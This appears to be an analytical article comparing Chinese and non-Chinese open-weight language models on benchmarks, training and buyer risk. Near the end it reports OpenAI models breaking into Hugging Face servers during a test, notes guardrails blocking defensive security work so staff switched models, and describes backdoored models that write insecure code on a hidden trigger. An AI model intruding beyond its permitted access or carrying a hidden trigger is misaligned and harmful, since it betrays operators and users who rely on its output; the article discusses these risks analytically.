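Among models small enough for a good laptop, there is no gap in scores. Inkling 2 Mini, with 26 billion parameters, scores 20 on version 5, the same as Qwen 3.8 27B, which Alibaba released 14 weeks earlier, in mid-August.

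The one-point gap among models that need a single large server is too small to be meaningful. Inkling 2 Small is probably smaller than GLM-5.3, whose predecessor, GLM-5.2, had 753 billion parameters. The comparison with DeepSeek may be less favorable, because the version of its Flash model released in July had only 304 billion.

The largest open-weight models come from Chinese developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion total parameters, Qwen 3.8 Max has 2.4 trillion and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 has 1.7 trillion, according to Willison (2026). The largest model from outside China, Ergo, has 1.1 trillion.

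The 15-point gap comes mostly from two tests. The table uses Artificial Analysis's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro where it published them, and the leaderboard figures from Amazon's table for the two office tests.

| Test | Inkling 2 Small | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi's lead in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 13.1% | 67% | 5.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 5.7% | 34% | 4.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 45.6% | 73.3% | 1.4 |
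| AA-Briefcase | 1527 Elo | 1672 Elo | 1.1 |
| HLE-Diamond | 29% | 37% | 0.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 25.4% | 25.5% | 0.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, CritPt v2 and GDP.pdf | – | – | About 2.5 |
| Whole index | 30.6 | 46 | 15.4 |

The two terminal tests account for 9.6 of the 15.4 points. On FrontierCode, the two models are level, although Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost five times as many parameters and costs seven to ten times as much per token. On this evidence, a company would gain little from the larger model if it wants help maintaining its code, but a great deal if it wants an agent to run scientific software from the command line.

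### How the distance has changed

Gaps measured on different versions of the index aren't strictly comparable, but they give a rough history. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that in the spring Nemotron 3 Ultra scored about 48, roughly 6 points behind the Chinese leader, Kimi K2.6, which scored 53.9. The gap soon widened. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, and Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max followed before the end of July. By August GLM-5.2 had 53 points, while Inkling had scored 41 in July.

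Even Qwen 3.8 27B, a model for laptops, scored 52 in August. Inkling, which has 36 times as many parameters, scored 41 in July. Artificial Analysis changed its graders between those dates, but this raised scores only slightly, by far less than the 11-point gap. On version 5, Qwen 3.8 27B still leads Inkling by 8 points.

Raschka's measurements on the Progress Index are the best available for early December. He looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score and counted the days since then.

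| Model on 3 December | Progress Index | First closed model to reach that score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
| Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

By this measure, the best American open-weight model is 84 days behind the best Chinese one. The figure is less precise than it looks because the best closed score rises in jumps, when a company releases a new model. Two open models can therefore differ by several points and still have the same number of days, while a one-point difference can add weeks.

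The gap may also change soon. Z.ai introduced GLM-5.4 on 23 November and promised to publish its weights after "necessary safety hardening", but Willison found the model available only through the company's paid coding plan. Tencent launched Hy4 in early November, following an open-weight preview in August with 770 billion total parameters.

### Size, computing power or training

Size seems to explain only about 5 points of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 15-point lead over Inkling 2 Small. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 4.7 times as many total parameters and 6 times as many active ones. The comparison between Inkling 2 Small and Inkling 2 Mini suggested that each doubling of total parameters adds about 2.4 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is a little over two doublings larger than Inkling 2 Small.

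But Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, suggests that size alone matters even less. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as Kimi K3 but received more post-training, the stage after pre-training that consists largely of reinforcement learning. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. When version 5 of the index launched three months later, Artificial Analysis named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, with 32 points, as the best models with released weights. Kimi K3 therefore scored at most 32, unless Artificial Analysis left it out. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was thus no more than a point or so ahead of Inkling 2 Small, and the additional post-training raised its score by at least 14 points.

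In Kimi's announcement, Moonshot attributes the gains to "substantially larger post-training compute". It also trained the model on hundreds of kinds of tasks at once and rebuilt much of the software that runs the tasks and checks their quality. The announcement doesn't include how much compute Moonshot used, so the contributions of more compute and better tasks are hard to separate. Extra reinforcement learning doesn't always help this much. Three more weeks of it added one point to Mistral Large 4's score, even though Mistral had reported in October that the gains had not begun to slow.

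Some of Moonshot's 14 points may reflect training on tasks that resemble the tests. Mistral's chart shows Kimi K3 at 21% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Moonshot reports 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's private test of long coding tasks, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. A large general improvement in programming should have raised the private score more, though a score can also rise slowly because the remaining tasks are very hard.

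However, Kimi K3.1 Pro came second only to Amazon's own model on all three sets of Amazon's private tests, and it beat GLM-5.3 by 14 points on the main set. Amazon had no reason to favor Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot could not have trained on the tasks. The most likely explanation is that Moonshot made a real and broad improvement, and that Terminal-Bench overstates it.

Size may still matter indirectly. A larger model stores more knowledge and partial skills from pre-training, and reinforcement learning can build on them. If so, the same training would have added fewer than 14 points to a model the size of Inkling 2 Small. Giving a smaller model a similar amount of post-training would test this. Ergo comes closest to such a test, with 39% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's total parameters and about half of its active ones. It scores 82% as many points as Kimi K3.1 Pro on the four tests in Amazon's table,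 which suggests that a developer outside China can close much of the distance without building a model as large as Moonshot's.

### Chinese data in American models

A developer's location is a poor guide to where its model's abilities come from. Thinking Machines built the first Inkling in the United States, but trained it partly on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. To train a model this way, a developer gives an existing model thousands of tasks, keeps the good answers and trains the new model to produce similar ones. The new model can learn ways of reasoning and using tools much faster than it would by trial and error.

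It is less clear whether Chinese models influenced Inkling 2 Small. Thinking Machines says it improved its "synthetic coding data pipeline", and synthetic data usually means material that another model has written or rewritten. That model could be Chinese, American or an earlier Inkling. Influence can also pass indirectly from one model to another. Inkling-Small learned from the first Inkling's feedback, so Kimi K2.5 probably influenced it even if Thinking Machines never used Moonshot's data for it directly.

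This kind of dependence is limited. Kimi K2.5 did not supply Inkling's pre-training data, design or computing power. Thinking Machines could have used another model, and Moonshot can't take back answers its model has already generated. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, Inkling would keep working, and Thinking Machines would lose only a convenient source of data for later models.

An American lab has reason to use a Chinese model for this purpose because the best American models are closed, and their developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. Willison describes a proposal from the analyst Ben Thompson for a US law that would stop American companies from imposing such terms. Thompson argues that the law would help American open models compete with Chinese ones, because developers of the American open models could train them on answers from the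 strongest American models.

Design ideas also spread between China and other countries. Z.ai introduced GLM-5.4, its first looped model, three days after Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which has a similar design. Neither company could have copied the other in three days, so both presumably drew on the same published research.

"Outside China" therefore reasonably describes who made a model and whose laws its maker has to obey, but it doesn't mean the technology is independent of Chinese models. A buyer who wants to avoid Chinese influence on a model's behavior would have to ask the developer which models generated the training data.

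### Why buyers want a model from outside China

Demand for open weights comes from companies that want lower costs and more control. Amazon says its customers asked for models they can run on their own hardware or customize with their own data. Axios reported in July that demand was growing. It also reported that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had recently attracted wide attention by complaining that closed models cost too much and leave customers unsure who owns what. These reasons apply equally to Chinese models, so they don't explain the preference for models from other countries.

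Pierre Stock of Mistral names two risks of using Chinese models. Future export controls may affect them, and someone could alter a model's behavior so that it sends a company's secrets to outsiders. He also told Nolan that banks, manufacturers, healthcare companies and other regulated customers ask above all for "business continuity". A US export-control directive showed the risk of interruption in June, when it forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. With public weights, Stock said, "it's impossible to cut off access".

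Continuity is a sound reason to choose open-weight models over closed ones, and the closed models that Stock's customers worry about are American. But it isn't a reason to choose Mistral over Moonshot, because a bank that has downloaded Mistral Large 4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep running it whatever happens in Paris or Beijing.

Export controls are a better reason to avoid Chinese models, because a government can make it illegal to use a model that a company has already downloaded. That possibility alone may be enough to deter a defense contractor or a bank. Replacing a model after two years means repeating the fine-tuning, testing and approvals, so a slightly weaker model that is unlikely to be banned could easily cost less overall.

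A company that adopts an open-weight model usually hopes to move to its successors, but no developer has promised to keep publishing their weights. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max in May, then released those of Qwen 3.8 Max in July. Thompson suggested that a speech by Xi Jinping in favor of open source may have influenced the change; if so, another speech could reverse it. But Axios said that Thinking Machines' later models may not all be open either. Buyers can reduce this risk by choosing models from a country with several active developers, such as China or the United States.

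### The case that origin doesn't matter

The strongest argument for ignoring a model's origin is that a weight file can't connect to the internet by itself. The software around it makes any connection, and the company running the model chooses that software. A model on a server without an outside connection can't send anything to its developer. Sending documents to Moonshot's own service would give a Chinese company access to them, so a sensible policy would distinguish between using a Chinese company's service and running its weights.

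Customers can use this distinction without owning servers. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, seven providers offered it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. A customer can choose a host in a country it trusts.

Hugging Face did this in an emergency. In July, OpenAI models broke into its servers during a test. Its staff first tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but safety guardrails blocked much of the work, so they switched to an open model from Z.ai. They needed a capable model that would do defensive security work, and evidently didn't rule one out because its developer was Chinese. This is one case at a company unusually comfortable with open models, and a hospital or a ministry might have decided differently.

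Self-hosting leaves one serious risk. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it sees a particular phrase or situation, and then to write insecure code or ignore part of its instructions. Blocking the network wouldn't prevent this, since the harm would be in the model's output. Testing might not reveal it either, because testers would have to come across the trigger. Agents make the problem worse because they need access to files and tools, and often to the internet.

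None of these sources shows that a Chinese developer has done this, and the risk isn't unique to China. Mistral doesn't publish its training data, so its customers, like Moonshot's, can't rule out a hidden behavior. Mistral's customers rely on its reputation and on European courts. Those are legitimate reasons to prefer a supplier, but they involve judging the company and its government rather than the weights.

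For ordinary work that people check anyway, such as drafting or sorting documents, a model's country of origin should matter little once a company runs the model itself. It should matter more when an agent writes security-critical code with little review, or when a change in the law would be expensive for the company. At the level of Inkling 2 Small, a company that chooses a model from outside China gives up almost no index points. A company that needs Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to work in a terminal gives up much more, though Ergo has reduced the difference.
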